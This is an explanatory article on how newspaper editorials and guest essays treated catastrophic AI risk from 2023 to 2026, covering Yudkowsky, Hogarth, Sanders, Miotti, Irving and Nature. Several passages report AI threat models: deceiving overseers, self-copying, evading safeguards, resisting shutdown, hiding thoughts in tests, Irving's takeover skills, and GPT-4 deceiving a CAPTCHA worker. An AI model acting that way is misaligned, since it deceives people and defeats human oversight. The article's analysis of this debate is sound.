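# Editorial and opinion-page positions on catastrophic AI risk, 2023–2026

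## How opinion pages work and what they were asked to judge

Since early 2023, opinion pages in newspapers, magazines and scientific journals have debated whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe and what to do about it. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control, with human extinction as the extreme case. The arguments have appeared in three kinds of article, which readers easily confuse.

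An editorial is an unsigned article in which a publication gives its own view; British papers call it a leader or leading article. A column is a signed article in which a writer with a regular slot gives their own view. A guest essay, which many papers still call an op-ed, is a signed article by someone outside the staff.

### Who speaks on an opinion page

At most large American newspapers, an editorial board of opinion journalists, working separately from the reporters, decides and writes the editorials. Newsday, a Long Island daily, says its newsroom staff never take part in choosing an editorial position. The New York Times says its board reaches a shared view through research and debate and "does not speak for the newsroom or The Times as a whole", a definition quoted by the Baylor Lariat, a student newspaper. Outsiders often miss this distinction. Columbia Journalism Review reported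 that some Taliban officials, angered by a video from the Times's opinion section, threatened to force the paper's Kabul bureau to close, although the bureau had not seen the video before its release.

Nearly all printed articles in The Economist, a London weekly, lack a byline, including news reports, so readers can't identify an editorial by its missing byline. The paper's own positions appear in its editorials, called leaders, which staff debate each week in meetings open to the whole editorial staff, according to The Economist's account of its practices in 2021. By the same account, its news stories also incorporate the paper's perspective, so the section label is a more reliable guide than tone. The Economist's *Should you be afraid of Elon Musk?* (2026), on the speed of AI progress, ran under the label "Leaders". Essays by outsiders appear in a section called By Invitation, almost always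 with the writer's name. The Economist (2026) noted that the section editor had made an exception for an anonymous Russian official, the editor's first in more than three years.

Owners differ in how much they involve themselves in editorial decisions. Newsday says its owners take no part in them. In February 2025, Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and owner of The Washington Post, announced that the Post's opinion section would defend "personal liberties and free markets" every day and leave opposing views to other publishers. Kellman (2025) reported in *Washington Post owner Jeff Bezos says opinion pages will defend free market* that the opinion editor, David Shipley, resigned rather than lead the change. Bezos had already blocked an endorsement of Kamala Harris for president that the Post's editorial staff had prepared. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Patrick Soon-Shiong, who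 owns the Los Angeles Times, did the same at his paper.

Folkenflik (2025), in *‘Washington Post’ editorials omit a key disclosure*, found in October that three Post editorials within two weeks had matched Bezos's business interests without disclosing them. One defended the demolition of the White House's East Wing for a ballroom that Amazon was helping to pay for. Another praised small military nuclear reactors, a year after Amazon had bought a stake in a reactor company to power its data centers. The third pressed Washington, D.C., to speed up approval of self-driving cars, less than three weeks after Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, had named the city as its next market. This doesn't prove that Bezos ordered the editorials, since a board that believes in free markets might have written all three unprompted. But a Post editorial against AI rules has at least three possible explanations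 (the page's declared position, the owner's interests, and the writers' own convictions), and readers can rarely tell from the text alone which applies.

The Economist's structure makes that kind of intervention harder. No one may hold more than half of its shares or cast more than a fifth of the votes at a general meeting, and independent trustees must approve the appointment of the editor. The company still has some ties to the AI industry. In 2021 its board included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind. That board manages the business, but according to Tani (2026), in *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable*, writers rather than the business side have traditionally set the publication's direction.

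An outlet can print a guest essay without agreeing with it. The New York Times dropped the term "op-ed" in 2021 partly to make this clearer. Its opinion editor, Kathleen Kingsbury, wrote that readers in research sessions had immediately understood what "guest essay" implied about the writer's relationship to the paper (her note is reproduced in full in Picciano (2021), *The New York Times to Drop the Term “Op-Ed” for “Guest Essay”*). Some outlets go further and publish opposing essays. In September 2026 the news site Zeteo ran *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, by Soares (2026), with an editor's note promising a reply the next day from Paris Marx, a technology critic who doubts the warnings. The magazine Persuasion published Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty banning superintelligence, and then *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, which rejects it.

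Editors still exercise judgment when they choose which essays to publish. Kingsbury wrote in the same note that her section had "our thumb on our scale in the name of progress, fairness and shared humanity". A guest essay is therefore evidence that editors thought an argument worth their readers' time, but only weak evidence that they believed it.

### The events that editorial writers answered

Most editorials respond to news, and on this subject a few events prompted much of the writing:

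- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank, publishes an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, releases a one-sentence statement on extinction.
- November 2023: the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosts an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.
- 2024–2026: legislators in California, New York, Illinois and other US states take up bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day.
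- September 2026: Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls for a slowdown in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, after more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had backed a petition for an international means of throttling development, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described in July.

The two statements of 2023 gave editors quite different things to judge. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer; if that failed, governments should impose one. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make systems "safe beyond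 a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for lasting measures, including new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and liability for harm. Its reasons ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", so an editorial writer could accept some and dismiss others.

The signatures drew as much news coverage as the letter's text. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 on 29 March, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the chief executive of the AI developer Stability AI. The total later passed 31,000. Pranksters had added false names after the letter leaked ahead of its release, and the organiser, the Future of Life Institute (2023), conceded to the press two days later that not every genuine signatory agreed with it "a hundred percent".

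The May statement declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it made no demands. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Leaders from Meta had not signed. The sentence was easy to endorse because it proposed no policy, and it did not specify what a company that agreed with it should stop doing.

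### The argument for catastrophe, and the doubts

The usual argument starts with claims about how fast AI will progress, which Williams (2026) sets out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. Within a few years, the argument goes, AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems. This feedback loop will quickly produce superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. Superintelligence will then transform the world soon after it arrives, whereas electricity took decades to do so.

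For those steps to end in catastrophe, the argument also needs the premise that developers cannot reliably give such a system the goals they intend, a problem researchers call alignment. A system with the wrong goals would have reason to resist correction, since being switched off would make almost any goal harder to reach. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* summarized researchers' fears that such a system might deceive its overseers, copy itself or evade safeguards. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, wrote that without more robust alignment he expected people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence, and that most people could then die.

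AI could also lead to disaster without going rogue, by making it much easier for people to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, regards this power as the more basic danger, and thinks many people have dismissed the whole risk because they found the rogue-machine story implausible. Editorial writers who mention "catastrophe" do not always make clear which danger they mean. The two need different remedies, since a reliable off-switch does little to stop a person who wants to use AI to build a weapon.

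Much of the public force of these fears comes from numerical estimates. Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and Musk has put it as high as 20 percent. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Amodei's 25 percent refers to things going "really, really badly", which is a broader outcome than extinction. These figures should not be averaged. Axios pointed out that people inside AI labs can use 10 percent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody outside would board a plane at those odds.

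Doubters object to different steps in the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Some reject superintelligence itself. The reply to Miotti in Persuasion treats the runaway machine as a stock figure of science fiction, and the computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the dangerous incidents so far come from reckless experiments by companies chasing a fantasy. Others accept that AI is becoming dangerous but question the leap to extinction. The physicist Davila Montenegro argues in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (2026) that evidence for a major cyberattack cannot establish the probability of human extinction. To predict extinction by a given year, a forecaster must separately show that dangerous capabilities will appear, that companies will deploy them and that they will defeat every safeguard. This seems the stronger objection, because it holds even if AI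 progress stays fast. However, it challenges the confidence of a forecast without ruling out extinction, and Davila Montenegro sees good reasons to investigate catastrophic risks.

A third doubt is about motive. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Companies benefit when people think their product is immensely powerful, and they may also benefit from rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow, which economists call regulatory capture. But a claim can be true even if it benefits the company making it, and some of the warnings come from employees who have resigned. Many critics add the present-harms argument, that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the damage AI does now.

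Writers who doubt that AI will cause extinction may still want it regulated. The reply in Persuasion calls for a thoughtful regulatory framework. Newport wants outside intervention in the laboratories because he finds their pursuit of superintelligence absurd. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, argues against AI doom but distinguishes it from AI safety. An editorial's view of the danger therefore needs to be read separately from its view of the remedy.

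### Five questions for an editorial

The same five questions can be put to every editorial, whatever event prompted it:

1. Is catastrophe a credible risk?
2. Who should act: companies, governments or both?
3. Should development pause, meaning a halt in training more capable models, or slow down without a full halt?
4. Should rules be mandatory, or are voluntary promises enough?
5. Which level of government should make the rules: state, national or international?

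A short editorial in the Guardian (2023), published the week of the Bletchley Park summit, shows how these questions can be answered. It was headlined "the threat is too grave for Sunak's light-touch approach". It opens with a common comparison between AI and nuclear energy, including "a credible risk of existential calamity if it all goes wrong". That is close to a yes on the first question, but the paper attributes the comparison to unnamed others, so the headline is stronger evidence. The paper then says that nuclear weapons are expensive and hard to acquire, whereas AI can distribute great power cheaply, which suggests more worry about who holds the technology than about machines escaping control.

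The paper's answer to the second question is the government, particularly the prime minister, whose hesitation it blames on his fear of stifling innovation. It objects to weak rules rather than the speed of research, so its complaint supports neither a pause nor a slowdown. Its opposition to a "light touch" suggests support for mandatory rules, but it doesn't specify any. The paper wants Britain to match Washington and Brussels, which it credits with already addressing the problems, so it is demanding national action even though the occasion was an international meeting.

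Editorial boards with very different concerns can recommend similar remedies. Charleston City Paper's *Congress must step up to regulate AI* (2026), an editorial in a South Carolina weekly, likens AI to the food additives high-fructose corn syrup and Red Dye No. 3, a comparison unrelated to extinction. The headline gives the board's answers to the second and fifth questions.

### Gaps in the evidence

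Many of these texts are behind paywalls. The Economist has a hard paywall, as Tani noted, and a reader who sees only a headline and summary may learn who an editorial board thinks should act but miss its conditions. Some texts are also available as copies. The Economist's July 2026 leader circulated on a Korean discussion forum, and the Guardian editorial on a personal blog. Republication can obscure whose view a piece expresses. The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) is a signed column by John Thornhill of the Financial Times, so it is not the editorial view of either paper. Editorials can also change after publication. According to Folkenflik, the Post added a mention of Amazon's donation to its ballroom editorial a day later without telling readers.

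The record is also uneven because some boards write little. Semafor reported, ahead of New York's 2025 mayoral primaries, that The New York Times had decided to publish fewer editorials and had offered several board members other jobs or buyouts. A board that publishes fewer editorials may skip AI for reasons unrelated to its members' beliefs. Only a search of the paper's archive can confirm that a board has not written about AI, and even then its silence shows which subjects it chose, not its position on the risk.

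## Guest essays calling for a shutdown or a ban, from TIME in 2023 to 2026

On 29 March 2023, the day the Future of Life Institute released its pause letter, TIME published a guest essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had refused to sign the letter. Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, had been warning about superintelligence for about twenty years. He wanted governments to stop the training of powerful AI everywhere, with no end date.

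### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky respected the signatories and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing. But the letter dealt with AI that competes with humans, and he was worried about what happens once AI becomes smarter than humans. He wrote that nobody can calculate in advance where the dangerous thresholds are, and that a laboratory might cross one without noticing. Researchers had needed more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to GPT-4. He thought that making a superhuman system safe, in the minimal sense that it doesn't kill everyone, could easily take another thirty years, far longer than the proposed pause.

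His case for expecting extinction has five steps:

1. Modern AI systems consist of huge arrays of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.
2. An AI could in principle care about people, but nobody knows how to instill that care. The likely product is a system that doesn't do what its makers want and is indifferent to living things.
3. Indifference is enough for disaster, because people are made of atoms that the system could use for something else.
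4. Humans would lose a conflict with such a system completely, as a ten-year-old would lose at chess to a top chess program. Nor would the system stay inside computers. Laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences that customers email to them, so it could order the parts for artificial life forms.
5. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but here the first serious failure would kill everyone who might have learned from it.

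He found no adequate preparation for this. OpenAI planned to have a future AI work out how to align AI, and DeepMind, he wrote, had no plan at all. Apart from his reasoning, his evidence was the attitude of the people involved, not experiments or surveys: the chief executive of Microsoft boasting that he had made Google "dance", and researchers who privately expected a catastrophe but kept working because others would carry on without them. He also quoted an email from his partner about a girl, Nina, who had just lost a tooth, and wrote of the fear that she would not live to grow up.

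He wants governments to close the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a system. They would lower the cap over the years, because better algorithms let a smaller cluster do the same work. They would also track every GPU sold and allow no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also argues that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

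### Where the argument is weakest

Between the second and third steps, Yudkowsky moves from saying that developers can't choose a system's goals to confidently predicting that those goals will be lethal. But if developers can't choose the goals, that only makes them hard to predict. Rohin Shah has given one reason to expect a milder outcome, which is that companies will mostly train models on tasks lasting a week or perhaps a month. That is too short for taking over the world to pay off, he argues, so the models won't learn to attempt it. Geoffrey Irving, who worked with Shah at DeepMind and was until recently the chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that this was "a completely wrong argument". Yudkowsky's case requires a system that plans well, wants something over the long run and finds people in its way, even if it has never practiced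 a takeover. Shah's argument gives a reason to doubt that training will produce such long-run wants, and the 2023 essay doesn't settle whether it will.

The proteins-by-email scenario is also weak. Getting from a custom protein to a working artificial organism would take much laboratory work, and intelligence may not be enough to avoid it. Irving's own essay for TIME, in October 2026, doesn't rely on new biology. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) lists the four skills that he thinks would be enough: hacking, to take over computers and move between them; persuasion, to get people to act for the system; concealing its thoughts; and coordination among many AI agents. He says companies deliberately train for skills very close to these. That makes a loss of control easier to imagine, though a system that could seize control would still need some means of killing everybody.

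A critic of the claim that humanity gets only one try can say that AI improves gradually, so dangerous systems should fail in small ways before any fails in a large one. But lessons from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones. Reed, who interviewed Irving in mid-2026, reports Irving's view that the companies' safety plans could work, but that all the evidence for them comes from models still below human level in important respects. A system that can hide its thoughts might also behave well in every test. Companies have trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4 since 2023 without causing human extinction. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, since he was writing about superhuman AI and gave no date, but it does mean he gave readers no prediction they could check before the catastrophe.

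He also confidently called universal death "the obvious thing that would happen", but a much smaller risk would justify a lot of effort. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) admits that he doesn't know how worried to be. He still joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute, and points out that cutting the risk by 0.1 percent would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

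The same arithmetic makes the military part of Yudkowsky's plan harder to defend. Suppose, for illustration, that enforcing the halt added a 5 percent chance of a nuclear war that killed two billion people. The expected death toll would be 100 million, or 1.25 percent of the eight billion people now alive, so the halt would have to lower the chance of extinction by at least 1.25 percentage points to break even. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain would readily accept that risk, but someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent would have to reject it, because even eliminating that chance entirely would not offset the expected deaths. (Counting future generations would make the required reduction much smaller.) The case for Yudkowsky's policy therefore depends on his confidence that extinction is likely, in a way that the case for milder policies doesn't.

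A halt might also fail. Chipmakers would keep improving their products, so a secret violation would get cheaper every year unless chip tracking was nearly perfect. The treaty proposal *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* is modeled on arms control but acknowledges two differences, both of which give more people a reason to cheat: private companies build AI, whereas governments own nuclear weapons, and the most dangerous AI systems are also the most useful.

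Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, raised a different objection to a later proposal to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. In remarks reported by the Marketing AI Institute, he argues that nobody can show superintelligence is safe without building it, so such a ban would end with an official body building it and giving governments unmatched power. Yudkowsky's proposal avoids this problem by exempting no government, but it leaves no obvious way to end the halt.

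### Laughter at the White House, and the air strikes

The essay came up at a White House press briefing within a day. On 30 March, the date on the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), the Fox News correspondent Peter Doocy told Jean-Pierre that an expert expected "literally everyone on earth" to die without an indefinite pause. The room laughed, according to Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling*. "Would you agree that does not sound good?" Doocy asked. Jean-Pierre also laughed and complimented his delivery. The Independent's report mentioned her laugh in its headline, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* (Asher, 2023).

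Early in the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that death was the "most likely" result, and only under something like present conditions. He had dropped both qualifications by the final lines, and Doocy's summary also left them out.

Jean-Pierre's serious answer was that the government had "a comprehensive process in place" and had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. The blueprint covers safe and effective systems, discrimination by algorithms, data privacy, notice to the people affected and the option of a human alternative, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. These mostly protect against harm from AI systems already in use and had little bearing on what Doocy had asked. Fox also asked the National Security Council, which had not commented more than 24 hours later.

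Outside Washington, the argument was about the air strikes. Some critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, and some claimed he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He answered both accusations in notes dated 30 and 31 March.

The text supports him on nuclear weapons. He had asked governments to destroy a dangerous data center even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, so the risk of nuclear war in his plan comes from the other side's response. He wrote that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

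The charge that he advocated violence is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky replied that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, that lawful force differs from what people ordinarily mean by "violence", and that he had spelled out the harm his plan could cause so that opponents could argue it was too great. That is a fair defense of his frankness, but a country that never signed a treaty hasn't agreed to its enforcement, and he conceded that most international agreements bind only their signatories. He called an alliance that would strike outsiders "extraordinary" and offered Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the precedent doesn't cover a strike on a nuclear-armed country, the case he most needed it for. He did call for air strikes, by governments and as a last resort, but he also wrote that he didn't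 expect any government to adopt the plan.

### Two other essays of spring 2023

Five days before Yudkowsky's essay, The New York Times published a gentler one by the historian Yuval Noah Harari with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, the three ask readers to imagine boarding an airplane when half of the engineers who built it see a 10 percent chance that it will crash and kill everyone on board. The figure comes from a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI researchers, half of whom put the chance of human extinction from AI, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10 percent or more.

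The comparison makes the survey look more reliable than it is. Aircraft engineers can estimate the risk of a crash from tests and accident records, but the researchers were guessing about machines that nobody had built. The survey question also included outcomes in which people survive but are left powerless, while everyone on the imagined plane dies. The writers' argument about consent is stronger, because passengers can refuse to board a plane, while companies racing to build large language models were, in their words, trying "to put all of humanity on that plane".

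Ian Hogarth, who has backed more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, was also troubled by the question of consent. The Financial Times published his long essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, in April 2023. Hogarth (2023) describes a dinner at which an AI researcher told him that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task a human can, was "possible from now onwards". After he got home, he became angry, on behalf of his four-year-old, that a few private companies could make decisions affecting every life on Earth. He included himself among the people responsible. He had also signed the pause letter that Yudkowsky found too weak.

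Hogarth wrote that the computing power used to train the largest systems had grown a hundred-millionfold in ten years. His own research for 2021 had found fewer than 100 people working on alignment across the main laboratories, with alignment researchers making up about 2 percent of DeepMind's staff and 7 percent of OpenAI's. He also described a safety test in which GPT-4 pretended to be a person with poor eyesight to persuade a hired worker to solve a puzzle meant to screen out bots. The numbers are good evidence that companies were neglecting safety research, but they are little help in estimating how likely a catastrophe is, which Hogarth, unlike Yudkowsky, didn't claim to know.

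According to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), he asked the companies for more alignment research, more cooperation and some acceptance of government oversight. A later article on Today in the Markets, a finance site, reports that he also urged legislators to question the heads of the laboratories under oath. His boldest idea was a thought experiment called "The Island", in which researchers would work on God-like AI only inside one highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks. Attempts anywhere else would be illegal, and a system could leave only once it was provably safe. This is close to the institution that Ball fears, and Yudkowsky would have shut it along with the rest. But unlike Yudkowsky's halt, this one includes a condition for ending it.

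Hogarth understood what people might lose from a halt. He closed with his younger sister, a doctor who died of a brain tumor in 2015 while her family hoped for a new treatment. He wrote that he could see why people want to believe in a superhuman problem-solver.

### What the essays of 2026 demanded

By 2026 the writers had several different levers in mind.

On 2 April 2026 The Wall Street Journal printed *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, a guest essay by Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont. Sanders asked Congress to halt construction of new AI data centers until strong national safeguards were in place. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already written a bill, which his office presented on 25 March in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* as a way to "ensure the safety of humanity".

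In the Journal, Sanders put extinction last on his list of reasons, after jobs, loneliness, surveillance, deepfakes and electricity bills. The draft of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reverses the order, with experts' warnings of "catastrophic consequences" as its first finding. Sanders may have judged that newspaper readers care more about work than about extinction. Much of his evidence was about public opinion: 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, and 65 percent opposed new data centers where they lived. For the danger itself, he relied on quotations from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the 2023 pause letter. He described the letter's signatories as more than 1,000 "AI experts, including Elon Musk", although anyone could sign it. A few paragraphs earlier, he had named Musk among the billionaires investing in AI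 to expand their own wealth and power.

The bill has obvious gaps as a means of slowing dangerous AI, because companies could keep training models in their existing data centers or build new ones abroad. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, as warning that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services". Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs a group favoring AI safeguards, thought the White House was gambling by offering so little regulation, because if that approach failed, "plan B is Bernie".

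By September, Sanders had gone further, calling for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He said company leaders themselves now admitted they were losing control. His planned bill would direct the government to work with other countries toward a worldwide ban. Unlike the data-center bill, it would directly target the technology he says he fears.

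Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the subject, had been asking for such a ban for longer. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, a guest essay TIME printed on 23 September, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot", meaning an incident that reveals a danger before the worst happens. He favors a treaty. In June, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) had argued that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defense think tank, similarly proposes that Britain outlaw superintelligence on its own soil, then gather a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere.

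ControlAI cited recent events at the companies as evidence. In August, Bilge and Miotti (2026) reported in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* that OpenAI could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability in one of its models, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had since dismantled the team that assessed such ratings. This is evidence against relying on companies' promises, since OpenAI disbanded the team just when its work mattered most, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is close or that nobody could control it.

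Any ban also needs to define what it prohibits. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, Miotti proposed banning AI systems that can outsmart and overpower humans. But a regulator would have to recognize such a system before anyone finished training it. Yudkowsky's cap on computing power is cruder but easier to check.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, which TIME printed on 3 October, Irving (2026) asks for a pause rather than a permanent prohibition. He puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent, and expects human choices over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. He says he isn't claiming precision. The number reflects his view that researchers haven't settled several basic disputes about AI safety and won't settle them before it is too late to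 change course. Fifty percent is a natural way to express that ignorance, but it isn't a measurement, and the same ignorance is equally consistent with 20 or 80 percent. His case for acting before the disputes are settled holds at any of those figures.

A month later, in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving described how a pause might start. One leading laboratory would announce that it had stopped trying to make its models more capable, and would move its staff to alignment and products. It would define the pause in its own terms, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals. If other companies didn't follow, it would resume. The plan requires neither a treaty nor airstrikes. Its weak point is the promise to resume, because a rival that expects the pause to end can wait it out.

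*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, only partly belongs with these essays. Writing in The Guardian in the summer of 2026, they proposed a public takeover if the companies fail financially. Congress would then oversee the research side as it oversees national laboratories, and local or regional bodies would run the computing side like a water or power utility. They cite economic evidence that models lose their value within months, that the best ones behave much alike, and that Chinese and open-source competitors a few months behind give theirs away. They point to Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, which already run public AI laboratories, as examples.

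Catastrophe plays little part in this argument. Schneier and Sanders call the goal of replacing humans with general AI "fanciful", and they want to keep the laboratories working because the products are useful. Commenters on Schneier's blog objected that other companies would buy the pieces anyway, and said they didn't trust the present government with the technology. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's fears would add that a state-owned laboratory, like a private one, can build a dangerous system.

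### Who writes these essays now

In 2023, the essays calling for AI to be stopped or slowed came from an independent theorist, a historian writing with two critics of the industry, and an investor who felt guilty. The writers of 2026 include a senator with a bill and a scientist who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before advising a government. Editors chose all of these essays, so they are a poor sample of wider opinion. Writers like those of 2023 are also still making the case, as Soares, who wrote a book on extinction with Yudkowsky, did in Zeteo in September 2026. But the demand, which drew laughter in a briefing room in 2023, has since reached legislatures. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), a TIME news article, covers bills in both the United States and Britain.

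The later arguments rely less on imagined futures. Yudkowsky asked readers to picture an alien civilization thinking at millions of times human speed, whereas Miotti's group could cite a company's own danger rating. The later writers also ask for things that governments ordinarily do, such as passing a law or negotiating a treaty. Their proposals are easier to take seriously, but a coalition that bans superintelligence must still decide what to do about a powerful country that refuses to join. Yudkowsky's answer to that problem was the part of his essay that people found hardest to forgive. The problem has also become more pressing. In 2023 Hogarth wrote that American limits on chip exports made China unlikely to race ahead of DeepMind or OpenAI, but by 2026 Schneier and Nathan Sanders put Chinese companies only months behind.

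Calling for a pause no longer implies Yudkowsky's degree of despair, either. In *Geoffrey Irving*, a 2024 TIME profile, Irving called alignment a solvable problem on which researchers were making slow progress. When he and Yudkowsky began a debate at a conference in August 2026, Yudkowsky said he thought current human institutions could not align a superintelligence, and Irving signaled strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Irving nonetheless called for a pause in a TIME essay less than two months later.

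## Nature, Science and the dispute over present and future harms

In late June 2023, four weeks after the Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement, Nature, one of the world's most-cited scientific journals, published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Nature doesn't sign its editorials, so this was the journal's own view. It disputed that catastrophe was worth discussing, which the guest essayists who wanted to stop AI had taken for granted.

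### What Nature argued in 2023 and in 2016

The editors thought that doomsday talk did damage in two ways. First, they wrote, the image of AI as an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop and control it, which benefits technology companies by bringing in investment and weakening the case for regulating them. Second, doomsday talk lets "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the debate about risks and rules. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies AI's social consequences, told the journal that open letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

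The editors pointed out that countries were already racing to build AI-powered weapons, which made "catastrophic conflict" more likely. They allowed that such a war might count as doomsday, though not the kind that people were discussing. They objected to the story in which a machine threatens humanity, not to the idea that AI could contribute to mass death.

The editors also called on companies to agree on standards, test products thoroughly before release and give all the data to independent regulators, as drug companies do with clinical trials. They called on governments to pass new laws and enforce existing ones, and on the organizers of the coming British summit to invite researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities that suffer them. In the summer of 2023 no American company had to show a regulator anything before releasing a chatbot, so the drug-trial model would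 have been a big change. Many people who fear extinction from AI want very similar rules, yet the editors ended by dismissing "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive.

In 2016 Nature's editors had been more sympathetic to the same fears. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, gave its mocking annual "Luddite award" to a loose group of people worried about AI, including Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. The editors responded with an editorial, quoted at some length in Symons's *Artificial concerns?*, that defended "legitimate concerns" about AI. They wrote that machines that outperform people at everything might improve themselves beyond human control, and that this extreme scenario "cannot be discounted". They added that this scenario got most of the public's attention, and that critics were wrong to treat every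 concern about AI as if it were this one. They then discussed mass surveillance, the loss of skilled jobs, and inequality by class, race and gender.

Despite their different headlines, both editorials argued that a dramatic story about a runaway machine was obscuring more ordinary dangers. In 2016, technology enthusiasts mocked that story and, with it, everyone who worried about AI. By 2023, the heads of the AI companies were telling the story themselves, and the editors suspected them of profiting from it. This explains the change in tone better than any new evidence about the danger does, especially since AI had become much more capable in the meantime.

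### Several arguments under one name

Academics had been making versions of the present-harms argument all spring. In May, two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), responded to Geoffrey Hinton's warnings by telling readers to notice "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". They wrote that experts had warned for years about harms AI was already doing, and that those harms deserved the attention. The University of Washington news release *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* presents a paper in which ethicists accuse industry leaders of monopolizing the discussion and blame the reporters who ask them for predictions of catastrophe.

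*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), posted on the blog of the machine-learning educators fast.ai the day after the extinction statement appeared, argues that a global priority should be both important and urgent. In mid-2023, it says, the world already faced a pandemic, a war that made nuclear conflict an imminent threat, and climate change. The post adds that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut their data centers and hand everything over to governments. The researchers should stop trying to make such systems safe and call for their elimination.

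This argument works well against the executives, who signed the statement and kept building AI, but less well against a professor who thinks the dangerous systems are ten years away and that learning to control them will take at least that long. For that professor, research on controlling them is urgent even though the catastrophe isn't imminent.

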